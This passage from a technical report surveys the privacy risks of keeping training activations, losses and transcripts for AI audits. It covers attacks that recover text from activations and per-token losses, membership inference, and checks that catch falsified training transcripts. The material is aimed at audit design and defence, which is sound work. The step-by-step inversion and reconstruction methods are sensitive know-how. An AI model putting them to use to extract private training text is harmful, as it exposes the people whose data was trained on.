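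Simulated audits are good for comparing resources because the researchers know the right answer in every case. They are much less useful for estimating how often a probe would catch a real developer or a real lie. The classifiers in the first two audits took only five numbers as input, and the lies came from a benchmark. A better probe might also perform better with the same access.

Goyal and colleagues did not need activations from a training run for any of these audits, because they replayed saved conversations through the finished models. Saved activations, like saved gradients, help an auditor mainly when the weights or the text will be unavailable later.

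### Why an activation identifies its text

People have often assumed that a model's layers discard so much detail that nobody could work back to the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved otherwise for models that process each token using only earlier ones. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Write *r*(*s*; θ) for the final layer's activation at the last token of a text *s*, in a model with weights θ. The theorem states that, with probability one,

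if *s* ≠ *s*′, then *r*(*s*; θ) ≠ *r*(*s*′; θ)

The vocabulary and the maximum length must be finite, and each block of the model needs at least one attention head. The developer must draw the starting weights from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and train by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, with batches of any size and step sizes between 0 and 1. The model's components must also be real-analytic (a power series describes them exactly around every point), as common smooth components are.

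In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two texts' activations as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a thin curve on a sheet of paper has no area. They construct weights that give the two texts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two texts identical activations, and gradient descent cannot move a region of weights that has volume into the set where the distance is zero.

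The theorem guarantees that activations differ, but not by how much, and it assumes exact numbers. A stored activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers has fewer possible values than there are sequences of 4,400 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so some of those sequences must share an activation. The proof is also limited to plain gradient descent, while most developers use methods that keep running averages of gradients.

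The experiments suggest that these gaps matter little for ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and never found two within a millionth of each other. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models.

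### Recovering the text token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an attack, SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. Like DAGER, it recovers the text one token at a time. The attacker tries each possible next token, runs the model and checks which one produces the stored activation.

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only the words "not", "very" and "ill", with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its activation at each position is the word's vector plus half the previous activation. Real models compute activations by a far more complicated rule, but the attack is the same. The developer has stored the activations for a three-word text, and the table shows the activation each candidate word would produce.

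| Position | Stored activation | "not" | "very" | "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2, after "not" | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| 3, after "not very" | (1.25, 1.5) | (1.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.5) |

Only "not" matches at the first position. After "not", only "very" matches at the second position, and after "not very", only "ill" matches at the third. The attacker needs at most nine checks, although 27 three-word texts are possible.

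For a real model, the number of checks is at most the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary. SIPIT usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered every token in all of these tests, which ran on one data-centre GPU:

| Model | Texts | Tokens in each | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 20 | 28 seconds |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 50 | 10 | 112 seconds |
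| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 50 | 10 | 549 seconds |

On the two larger models, SIPIT tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. At the speed of the Mistral test, recovering a 1,024-token sequence would take a little over three hours, or longer if later tokens take more time. That is practical for one valuable document but slow for a whole archive.

Recovering the text is much harder for an attacker who has only the last token's activation. The theorem implies that this activation identifies the whole text, so recovery is possible in principle. But the attacker can't confirm the text one token at a time and may have to search through whole candidate texts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

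### Which words the attacks get wrong

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered text from the last-layer activations of GPT-2 small. For each position, their method adjusts an embedding until it produces an activation close to the stored one, then tests real tokens near that embedding. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly when it could test up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when it could test up to 10,000 and had twice as many adjustment steps. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts in a set used to compare the two methods, and was at least 27 times as fast.

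Most of the attack's errors were in common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. It recovered names, technical terms and digits much more reliably. An average score can therefore understate the danger, because the words that identify a patient or a chemical are the easiest to recover.

The attacker can also check the recovered text by running it through the model and comparing the resulting activations with the saved ones. By the end of a ten-token text, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong than if all were correct.

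### Long texts, and attacks without the weights

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested much longer texts in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, and they name a curious safety auditor as a possible attacker. They recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the original tokens that the attack found with the share of its output that was correct. Some errors were close in meaning to the original, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

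One attack optimizes the whole text at once and works less well on deep layers. It exactly recovered 53% of short texts from the second of Llama 2's 32 layers, but only 4% from the last. Developers can't rely on depth for protection, though, because the running time of another attack, SIPIT, rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

Storing the checkpoint separately from the activations helps against these attacks. When Dong and colleagues used the weights of Llama 3 to attack a version that someone else had fine-tuned on medical text, their attack had an F1 score of 32 on mental-health questions, compared with 91 when the weights matched. SIPIT should also fail if the two sets of weights differ enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues did not test how large the difference must be.

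An attacker without any of the target model's weights can instead train a second model to turn activations back into text. Dong and colleagues did this by feeding their own texts to the target model and collecting the activations. Their second model reached an F1 score of 81.6 on texts of about 1,000 tokens. The method depends heavily on having similar text to train on. With a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the best scores were 90.8 on mental-health questions and 60.4 on coding problems.

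Someone who steals an archive can't send new texts to the model as it was partway through training. But much training data is public, so if the archive's labels identify some of the web pages, the thief can match those pages to their saved activations and learn from the pairs. This is another reason to label records with random document numbers.

### Describing activations in words

Auditors can legitimately use a similar technique, activation verbalization, in which a second language model describes an activation or answers questions about it. They might hope to find information that the first model contains but leaves out of its output. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single token's activation into a language model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to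 answer questions from the activations of all the tokens.

The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of the model, given the original text instead of activations, also scored 64%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method has found anything beyond the text.

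For a harder test, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and confirmed that it had learned them. Both methods then scored zero on all six kinds of question. When the verbalizing model had been trained on the biographies and the target had not, the verbalizing model gave answers that could not have come from the target. An auditor could easily mistake such answers for information from the target.

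Recovering the text from the activations of all its tokens worked far better. The same researchers trained Llama to do this, and it scored 95.5 out of 100 on BLEU, a word-overlap measure from machine translation. Reconstructions from a single activation scored between 3.5 and 13.3, depending on the models. Even from these poor reconstructions, a model could, in the best case, name the right currency for 44% of the countries, compared with 82% from the original text.

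For now, then, a thief who wants the text has better tools than an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

### A leak that the privacy check missed

A developer who tests each file separately can miss what two files reveal together. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes a system in which a data owner trains a small language model partly on rented cloud computers. The owner keeps the text and the first and last layers. The owner compresses activations to 64 numbers, scrambles them and adds noise before sending them to the cloud. Each message mixes 32 real activations with 48 decoys.

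The original privacy check measured how well an attacker could guess tokens from these activations. The system passed the check, which required that the best attack, allowing for statistical uncertainty, be no more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common token.

The owner also has to send gradients to the cloud so that the cloud's layers can learn. The loss ignored the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero, and anyone who looked at the gradients could pick out the real activations. This method worked on all 4,096 messages in each of nine runs. The original check did not examine the gradients.

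Identifying the real activations did not reveal much text. An attack on the gradients correctly identified only 0.65 to 1.5 more tokens per hundred than the constant guess, and Politis and Pappas do not claim to have reconstructed any sentences. The first configuration degraded the model too much to be usable, so they repeated the test on a usable one, with six runs on two collections of text. Every run failed by exceeding the one-point limit. The activations alone scored 0.4 to 0.8 on that measure, but activations and gradients together scored 1.4 to 2.2.

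Limiting the size of each activation's gradient and adding noise stopped the leak and raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. Politis and Pappas still don't call the system safe, because they did not measure five classes of attack. These include attacks that combine data from many training steps, which a thief could get from a training archive.

Their method is worth copying for an archive. They planted leaks of known strength to see what each measure could detect. They also ran one attack on unprotected activations, where it beat the constant guess by 24 points. Without such a test, a developer whose attack fails can't tell whether the record is safe or the attack is weak.

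### Smaller records

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing activations is in effect storing the text and should carry the same legal duties. That seems right for a full set of activations with a matching checkpoint. A developer could save less and still keep some of the audit value. The table compares four options for one layer of the example model, whose full activations take up 8.4 MB per sequence.

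| Record | Size per sequence | Tests against inversion | What a later auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 4 bytes | None found | Any question the probe wasn't built for |
| Average over positions | 8 KB | Only on sentence embeddings | Where in the text something happened |
| 64 sparse features per token | 262 KB | Only on other sparse activations | Anything the features don't capture |
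| Activations rounded to one byte per number | 4.2 MB | Some, on live models | Probably little |

A single probe score is far too small to contain a text. It is also nearly useless for answering a new question, and the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that a probe can fail on new cases of even the question it was trained to answer. Saving a score for every token is riskier. A four-byte score has many more possible values than the vocabulary has tokens, so an attacker with the weights and the probe might be able to repeat SIPIT's search. Per-token losses raise a similar concern.

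Averaged activations look like the best compromise for the lie-detection audit. Goyal and colleagues' probes used activations averaged over the reply and projected to 256 numbers, and still reached an AUC of 0.98. At two bytes per number, each record is 512 bytes, too small to encode an arbitrary text of more than about 270 tokens. SIPIT can't work on an average because it needs the activations at each position separately. But Dong and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered text from sentence embeddings, which are typically averages too, so short texts may still be recoverable. Someone who already has a text could also compute its average and look for a match in the records. The main drawback for the auditor is that a brief event in a long document almost disappears when averaged over 1,024 tokens.

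Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. It can also convert the list back into an approximate activation, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) explains. The 262 KB in the table assumes a dictionary of 65,536 features. Sparsity alone is weak protection. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) found that most of the leakage came from which entries were non-zero, and that their values added little. On language models, the attack in *What Does the Server See?* (2026) still worked against both sparsified activations and random noise.

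Neither result covers features from a sparse autoencoder, but an attacker who has the autoencoder could compute the features for each candidate token and compare them with the stored ones. If the features have readable labels, a thief could learn a document's topic from the labels alone. An auditor can only search for concepts that the autoencoder has features for.

Rounding has a similar weakness, because the attacker can round the candidates in the same way. SIPIT also provably tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, which is 0.5 at the third position in the three-word example. The SIPIT tests on Mistral and Llama used weights rounded to four bits, which is different from rounding the stored activations. Dong and colleagues tested rounding, dropout and two kinds of noise as defences. None fully prevented recovery, and stopping the trained translation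 model required enough distortion to badly damage the attacked model's output.

A developer can add much more noise to saved activations than to those in a running model, because the model's outputs don't depend on the saved copy. The noise hinders only auditors, who would have to train new probes on the distorted activations. Before deleting the originals, the developer could measure how much noise a probe can tolerate and still detect lies.

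## Loss records, from whole-run curves to single tokens

Losses take up far less space than activations or gradients. Every training run computes them anyway, and developers are more willing to publish them. How much a loss reveals depends on how much text it covers. An average over a large dataset reveals almost nothing about any one document, but a separate loss for every token in a document may be enough to reconstruct it.

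### Published loss curves

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that competitors can see from the figures where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

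The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures, which cover 13 models tested on the same held-out code (code kept out of training) from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year.

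Outsiders could therefore see a sharp acceleration from 13 numbers, which would fit in 52 bytes. They could learn almost nothing about anyone's text from these numbers, because each is an average over code that the models had not trained on. The drawback of publishing them is commercial.

A curve recorded during training has many more points. The example run of a trillion tokens takes about 1.9 million steps, and each point averages the losses of 512 sequences. Changing one sequence's loss by 1 moves the point by about 0.002. If losses typically vary by 0.5 between sequences, the average varies by about 0.02 from batch to batch, which hides the change. But some developers fine-tune on one example at a time, which makes each point the loss of a single example, so a developer should check the batch size before treating a curve as harmless.

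### What an average loss misses

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and behave well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An auditor who watched only pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress between those two models.

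Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, in Lorica's summary of Anthropic's view, is that developers would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

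Losses are also hard to compare between developers, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, for a total loss of 10. If one divides the passage into ten tokens and the other into eight, their average losses per token are 1 and 1.25. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this difference. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change. He also notes that the held-out dataset is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. That would help an auditor distinguish better methods from larger runs.

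A developer could also manipulate the average loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would have a very high loss on every word containing a Z, which could keep its average above an agreed limit. To catch this, an auditor would need losses detailed enough to show which parts of the text raised the average.

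### Loss traces and LT-IQR

Losses on single examples can help an auditor find out when a model learned something. If the loss on a weapons manual falls sharply between two checkpoints, the model probably learned some of the manual's content then. Researchers also use such losses to estimate how much a training step on one example changed a model's predictions on another.

A loss trace can also show which examples are most vulnerable to membership inference. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) wanted to find these examples without training the usual hundreds of comparison models. The final loss is a poor indicator, because a low value can mean either that an example was easy or that the model memorized it. The loss over the course of training helps to distinguish these cases, because it drops early for an easy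 example but stays high for an unusual one until the model memorizes it.

Their measure, LT-IQR, is the interquartile range of the trace:

LT-IQR = *Q*₀.₇₅ − *Q*₀.₂₅

Three-quarters of the losses are at or below *Q*₀.₇₅, and a quarter are at or below *Q*₀.₂₅. With five losses, these are the second-highest and the second-lowest. The table shows invented traces for three photographs over five epochs (passes through the training data).

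| Photograph | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | LT-IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Unusual, memorized late | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Very unusual, never fully learned | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The first two photographs end with the same loss but have clearly different LT-IQR values. Pollock and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Among 100 unusual images that the model eventually fitted well, 29% were vulnerable to a strong membership attack, compared with 12% of 100 that it never fitted well.

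The main test used 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and a model trained for 100 epochs. Pollock and colleagues first ran LiRA, the attack that Hayes and colleagues later used on language models, with 256 comparison models. They called an image vulnerable if LiRA identified it as a member at a threshold that wrongly accepts only one non-member in a thousand, and 2,435 images met that definition. Of the 250 images with the highest LT-IQR, the top 1%, 92% were vulnerable, compared with 21% of the 250 chosen by final loss and about 10% expected from a random choice.

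The 92% therefore measures how well a low-compute ranking matches the results of a compute-intensive attack. It isn't the chance that an attacker can tell whether an image was in the training data, since every image in the ranking was. LT-IQR also doesn't recover any part of an image. The top 250 included only 9% of the vulnerable images, though a list that short could include at most about 10%. The top 5% included 39% of them, with 76% precision.

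Precision in the top 1% ranged from 79% to 97% with other models and image collections. The average loss over the trace worked about as well as LT-IQR, so the exact formula matters little. Recording the losses added no measurable training time when the software could reuse values already computed. But the score has no natural cut-off, so a developer can use it to find the most exposed examples but not to tell how many are exposed enough to worry about.

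### Who benefits from a trace

Pollock and colleagues argue that LT-IQR helps developers much more than attackers, because attackers don't have the traces. Keeping traces for auditors weakens that argument. Someone who stole them could pick out the most exposed examples and concentrate on those, if the traces were labeled by example.

Earlier research shows that attackers can use loss traces. In 2022, *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* described an attack by someone who has only the finished model. The attacker trains a second model to imitate it and records the second model's loss on a candidate example as the imitation improves, which gives a substitute for the original trace. An attacker who stole an archive of traces would have the original.

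In tests on four image collections, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that events early in training largely determined which examples were highly vulnerable at the end (*Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*). A developer may therefore be able to compute the ranking during the run, act on it and then delete the traces.

It could also rank the examples afterwards without any traces. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derived a score that needs only the trained model and the data. They started with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs, and calculated how much higher the loss on an example would be if it had been left out of training. For *n* examples and *p* weights, the expected difference is approximately

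2ε²*h* / (*n* − *p*)

Here *h* measures how unusual the example's inputs are, and ε is how far its true answer is from the general pattern. An example is most exposed when both are large. The difference shrinks as the dataset grows, so each example becomes harder to detect. For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues apply a similar calculation to the last layer. Their score identified the highest-risk examples better than the loss or the gradient norm.

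Pollock and colleagues suggest removing the most exposed examples, which can make some remaining examples more vulnerable but lowers the overall risk. Dorseuil and colleagues rule out removal because it often exposes new examples. They would rather use the ranking to give the most exposed examples more protection during training.

### Language models trained in one pass

LT-IQR has been shown to work only on images that the model saw many times. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once, so each sequence has only one training loss and there is no spread to measure. A developer could build a loss trace by computing each sequence's loss at several checkpoints, but nobody seems to have measured how well LT-IQR works on such traces.

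Repetition also makes attacks on the finished model much more successful. Hayes and colleagues trained a language model with 44 million weights in two ways, with the same total amount of training. The attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often repeats the data, so its examples are probably more exposed than pretraining text.

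Even where the attack beats guessing on average, its result for a single text is unstable. Hayes and colleagues trained many models on different random selections of the data and measured how often the attack correctly recognised each training example. For many examples, the rate was close to 50%, and it varied so much that another random order of the training data could reverse the result. Longer texts and examples from late in training were easier to recognise. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts.

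A stored loss could show much more reliably whether a particular text was used in training. A thief who has a candidate letter, the checkpoint from one training step and the losses recorded for that step's 512 sequences can compute the letter's loss and compare it with the recorded ones. If losses range evenly from 1 to 4 and the record keeps four decimal places, there are 30,000 possible values, so a wrong letter has less than a 2% chance of matching one of the 512. The test works only if the letter filled a sequence by itself and the thief has the weights from that exact step. Amber has one checkpoint for about every 760 steps, so few of its sequences could be tested this way. A developer who records losses for the same examples at every saved checkpoint would expose all of those examples to the test, and each additional loss would make an accidental match less likely.

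The same comparison can narrow down a missing detail. Suppose the thief knows all of a 100-token letter except a seven-digit phone number, and the 10 million possible numbers would give the letter average losses spread evenly over a range of 0.2. A loss recorded to three decimal places has about 200 possible values in that range, so about 50,000 phone numbers would match it. With six decimal places, about 50 would match, if the thief could reproduce the calculation that precisely.

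### Rebuilding a text from its token losses

Some logs of token losses leak the text without any attack. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), a study of GPT-2, prints debugging output that lists each token's vocabulary number beside its loss. The vocabulary is public, so anyone can turn the token numbers back into text. Deleting them may not protect the text, because the losses alone can identify the tokens.

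An attacker with the checkpoint and the text so far can compute the probability of every possible next token. The recorded loss is the negative logarithm of the true token's probability, so the attacker can look for the token whose probability gives that loss. The table shows a model with a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "mild" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "severe" | 0.30 | 1.20 |
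| "chronic" | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| "fatal" | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A recorded loss of 1.20 means that the next token was "severe". The attacker adds it to the text, runs the model again to get new probabilities and uses the next recorded loss to identify the token after that. The model computes the probabilities of all tokens at once, so the attacker doesn't have to test each one separately, the way SIPIT does with activations. Rebuilding 1,024 tokens without mistakes would take about as much computation as generating that many with the model. If the record does not start from a known token, the attacker may have to try every token in the vocabulary as the first.

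A limited search found no published test of this attack, so the claim that it works is derived only from the definition of the loss. The closest experiments work backwards from a model's predictions to the text before them. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a method that recovers the prompt from the probabilities for a single next token. The recovered text was often very similar to the original and sometimes identical. But that method uses the probabilities of every possible next token, while a loss record keeps only one probability at each position.

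A log of the full list of probabilities reveals much more. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that this list contains all the information in the model's final activation. For the example model, 4,096 suitably chosen entries out of 32,000 would be enough. Such a log therefore needs the same protection as saved activations.

### Ties, rounding and wrong turns

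The attack becomes ambiguous when several tokens have nearly the same probability. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so if *k* tokens share the probability *p*, then *k* is at most 1/*p*. Since the loss ℓ equals −ln *p*,

*k* ≤ *e*^ℓ

At a given position, at most three tokens can have a loss of 1.20, while about 22,000 can have a loss of 10. Predictable tokens are therefore easy to identify even from a heavily rounded loss, while surprising ones, such as an unfamiliar surname or a dose, are harder.

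The number of tokens that match a recorded loss depends on the record's precision. Suppose the losses of all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary are spread evenly from 0 to 20. If a surprising token's loss is known to within a window of 0.1, about 160 tokens would match it. With a window of one millionth, which is roughly the precision of a four-byte number near 10, a second token would match in only about one in 600 cases.

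An attacker may not be able to use all that precision. Different chips and software round intermediate results differently, and dropout, if the developer used it, changes the recorded losses at random. If the attacker's calculations could be off by 0.01 in either direction, about 32 tokens would fit the recorded loss for a surprising word. Losses from a checkpoint a few hundred steps away could differ by much more. It is safest to assume that an attacker has a released model's final weights, so token losses that an auditor computes with those weights may be more exposed than losses recorded midway through training.

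A wrong choice affects every later prediction, because the attacker then gives the model the wrong text. Errors can build up, but this can also reveal them. A recorded loss of 0.05 means the model gave the true token a probability of about 0.95. If no token has a probability near 0.95 after the attacker's chosen word, that word was probably wrong. The attacker can keep several versions of the text and drop those that stop fitting the recorded losses. Two similar surnames might lead to almost the same predictions and be hard to tell apart, at least until the name appears again and the model confidently predicts the repetition.

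Rounding each token's loss to one byte would probably not make the record safe. In a text with an average loss of 2, the model fails to predict about 2.9 bits per token (2 / ln 2). One byte holds 8 bits, so the rounded losses could still hold enough information to recover the text. Only a test could show how much of it an attacker would get.

Averaging removes far more information. If the developer stores one four-byte loss for every 128 tokens, each value holds at most 32 bits, while the text it covers contains about 370 unpredictable bits. The example model would need eight such values per sequence, and an auditor could still see roughly which part of a document the model had learned. Averaging gives less protection to passages the model predicts almost perfectly. At an average loss of 0.1, 128 tokens contain only about 18 unpredictable bits, so a precise average might identify the text,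 but an attacker with the model could probably extract much of such a passage anyway.

An auditor may need the loss on each token, for instance to check whether a model learned the quantities in a recipe or only its wording. The auditor can recompute these losses if the developer still has the text and a checkpoint.

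## Training transcripts for outside verification

A saved loss, gradient or activation helps an auditor only if it is genuine, and a developer with something to hide could fake it. Researchers working on this problem ask for a more complete record, called a training transcript. It contains the training data in order of use, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. An outsider can use it to check how the developer trained the model. But a thief who steals a whole transcript doesn't need an attack to recover the training text, because the transcript contains it. It is hard to let an auditor check a transcript without giving them a readable copy.

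### What the developer hands over

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes transcripts as part of a system to enforce rules on large training runs, including agreements between rival states. AI chips would occasionally copy the model weights in their memory and save a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the copy changes. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit calculated that about 3,000 inspections a year at a company with 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run, the size of the one that trained Google's PaLM model, within 30 days of its end.

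This system would need a much bigger archive than an audit of one model would. Without a transcript, inspectors can't tell whether a copy of the weights came from a large run or a small one, so the developer needs a transcript for every run on the chips the inspectors pick. Because inspectors pick the chips at random, the developer would have to keep transcripts of every training run, including a small fine-tuning run on hospital letters.

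*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops ways to check whether a training transcript is true. Its goal is Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol that lets a developer prove to an auditor which data produced a model's weights. The protocol extends proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. A lying developer is harder to catch than someone who stole a model, because the developer has the real transcript and may use more computing power on a fake than on the original run.

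### Retraining segments in a fixed order

The most direct check is for an auditor to start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next segment of the run and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because chips don't always round in the same way. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved in the original and repeated training. If the weights moved a distance of 10 each time and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The auditor must set the limit on this error loosely enough for honest developers to pass, which also leaves some room for cheating.

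A dishonest developer could still prepare a transcript that passes. It could choose "random" starting weights close to the finished model, or design training examples whose gradients push the weights in the direction it wants. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

*H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, ∘ means joining end to end, and *r* is a random number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example produces a new seed, which changes both, so a developer writing an example can't know what weights the model will have when it trains on that example.

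The method requires the developer to have all the data, or at least a large block of it, before training on it. It therefore doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. This gap is bigger now than in 2023 because so much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

### The memorization test

Retraining is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test. They found that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. Their memorization score for an example *d* at a checkpoint *W* is

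*M*(*d*, *W*) = average validation loss at *W* − loss on *d* at *W*

The validation loss comes from similar text that the developer kept out of training. The table shows an invented example before and after the segment that contains *d*.

| | Checkpoint before | Checkpoint after |
|---|---|---|
| Average validation loss | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Loss on the example | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Memorization score | 0 | 0.38 |

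The model's loss fell by 0.02 on text in general but by 0.40 on this example, so the score rose by 0.38. If the developer had never used the example, the loss on it would probably have fallen by only about 0.02.

The main experiment trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. For each segment of the data, the average score was highest at the first checkpoint after that segment and gradually declined from there. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the data. It was clearer in the version with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million, where it became faint near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

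The auditor needs only a small sample. For each segment, Choi and colleagues computed losses on 1% of the examples at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of validation data and of other training data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on an example, so the whole test takes 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3%, of the original run's computation. Retraining any one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6%.

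### Which deceptions the tests catch

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false transcript with GPT-2.

| Deception | Caught by the memorization test? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining parts of two runs and presenting them as one | Yes | The weights jump at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | Yes | Retraining would not reproduce them |
| Claiming data that the developer never used | Yes, even when only 5% of a segment was missing | Retraining can confirm it |
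| Training on extra data without declaring it | No | Retraining the right segment |

To detect unused data, the auditor counts the claimed examples that the model memorized unusually little, meaning those with score changes below the 10th percentile of the validation data. Unused examples should behave like validation data, so about 10% of them should fall below that threshold. If only 2% of the claimed examples do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

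The test can't find undeclared data because the auditor doesn't have that text to test. Retraining revealed such data when the developer added 5% computer code to one segment, but that is about 25 million tokens, or hundreds of books. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. It would also miss a single weapons manual, which an auditor worried about hazardous data would want to find.

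### The same test in a thief's hands

The memorization test is a form of membership inference. A thief with a patient's letter and two stolen checkpoints can compute the letter's loss at both, compare it with the loss on similar public text instead of the validation data, and look for the same jump. They don't need the training data, the seeds or the settings. With a longer series of checkpoints, they could also learn roughly when the model saw the letter. The score fades after its peak, so checkpoints from the middle of a run can reveal membership that is much harder to detect in the finished model.

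The auditor does have an advantage because they can test many examples together. Suppose that 70% of the examples in a segment have a score change above the median for the rest of the training data. One letter above the median is weak evidence, since half of the other texts are above it too. With 100 letters, about 70 would be above the median, compared with 50, give or take 5, by chance. A thief with one letter would often get only a hint, while someone with 100 letters from the same clinic could be nearly certain that the developer had used the clinic's files.

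Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor receives the data, weights and code and keeps them secure. They leave protecting these from the auditor to future work. Researchers have since explored several ways to do this, some of which Shavit had already outlined.

### Hashes committed in advance

The developer can give the auditor hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints and keep the originals. If it later shows the auditor a different document or checkpoint, the hash won't match. Hashes take very little compute and storage. Shavit suggests committing to the data and settings before training starts, when the developer can't yet know which weights the chips will record.

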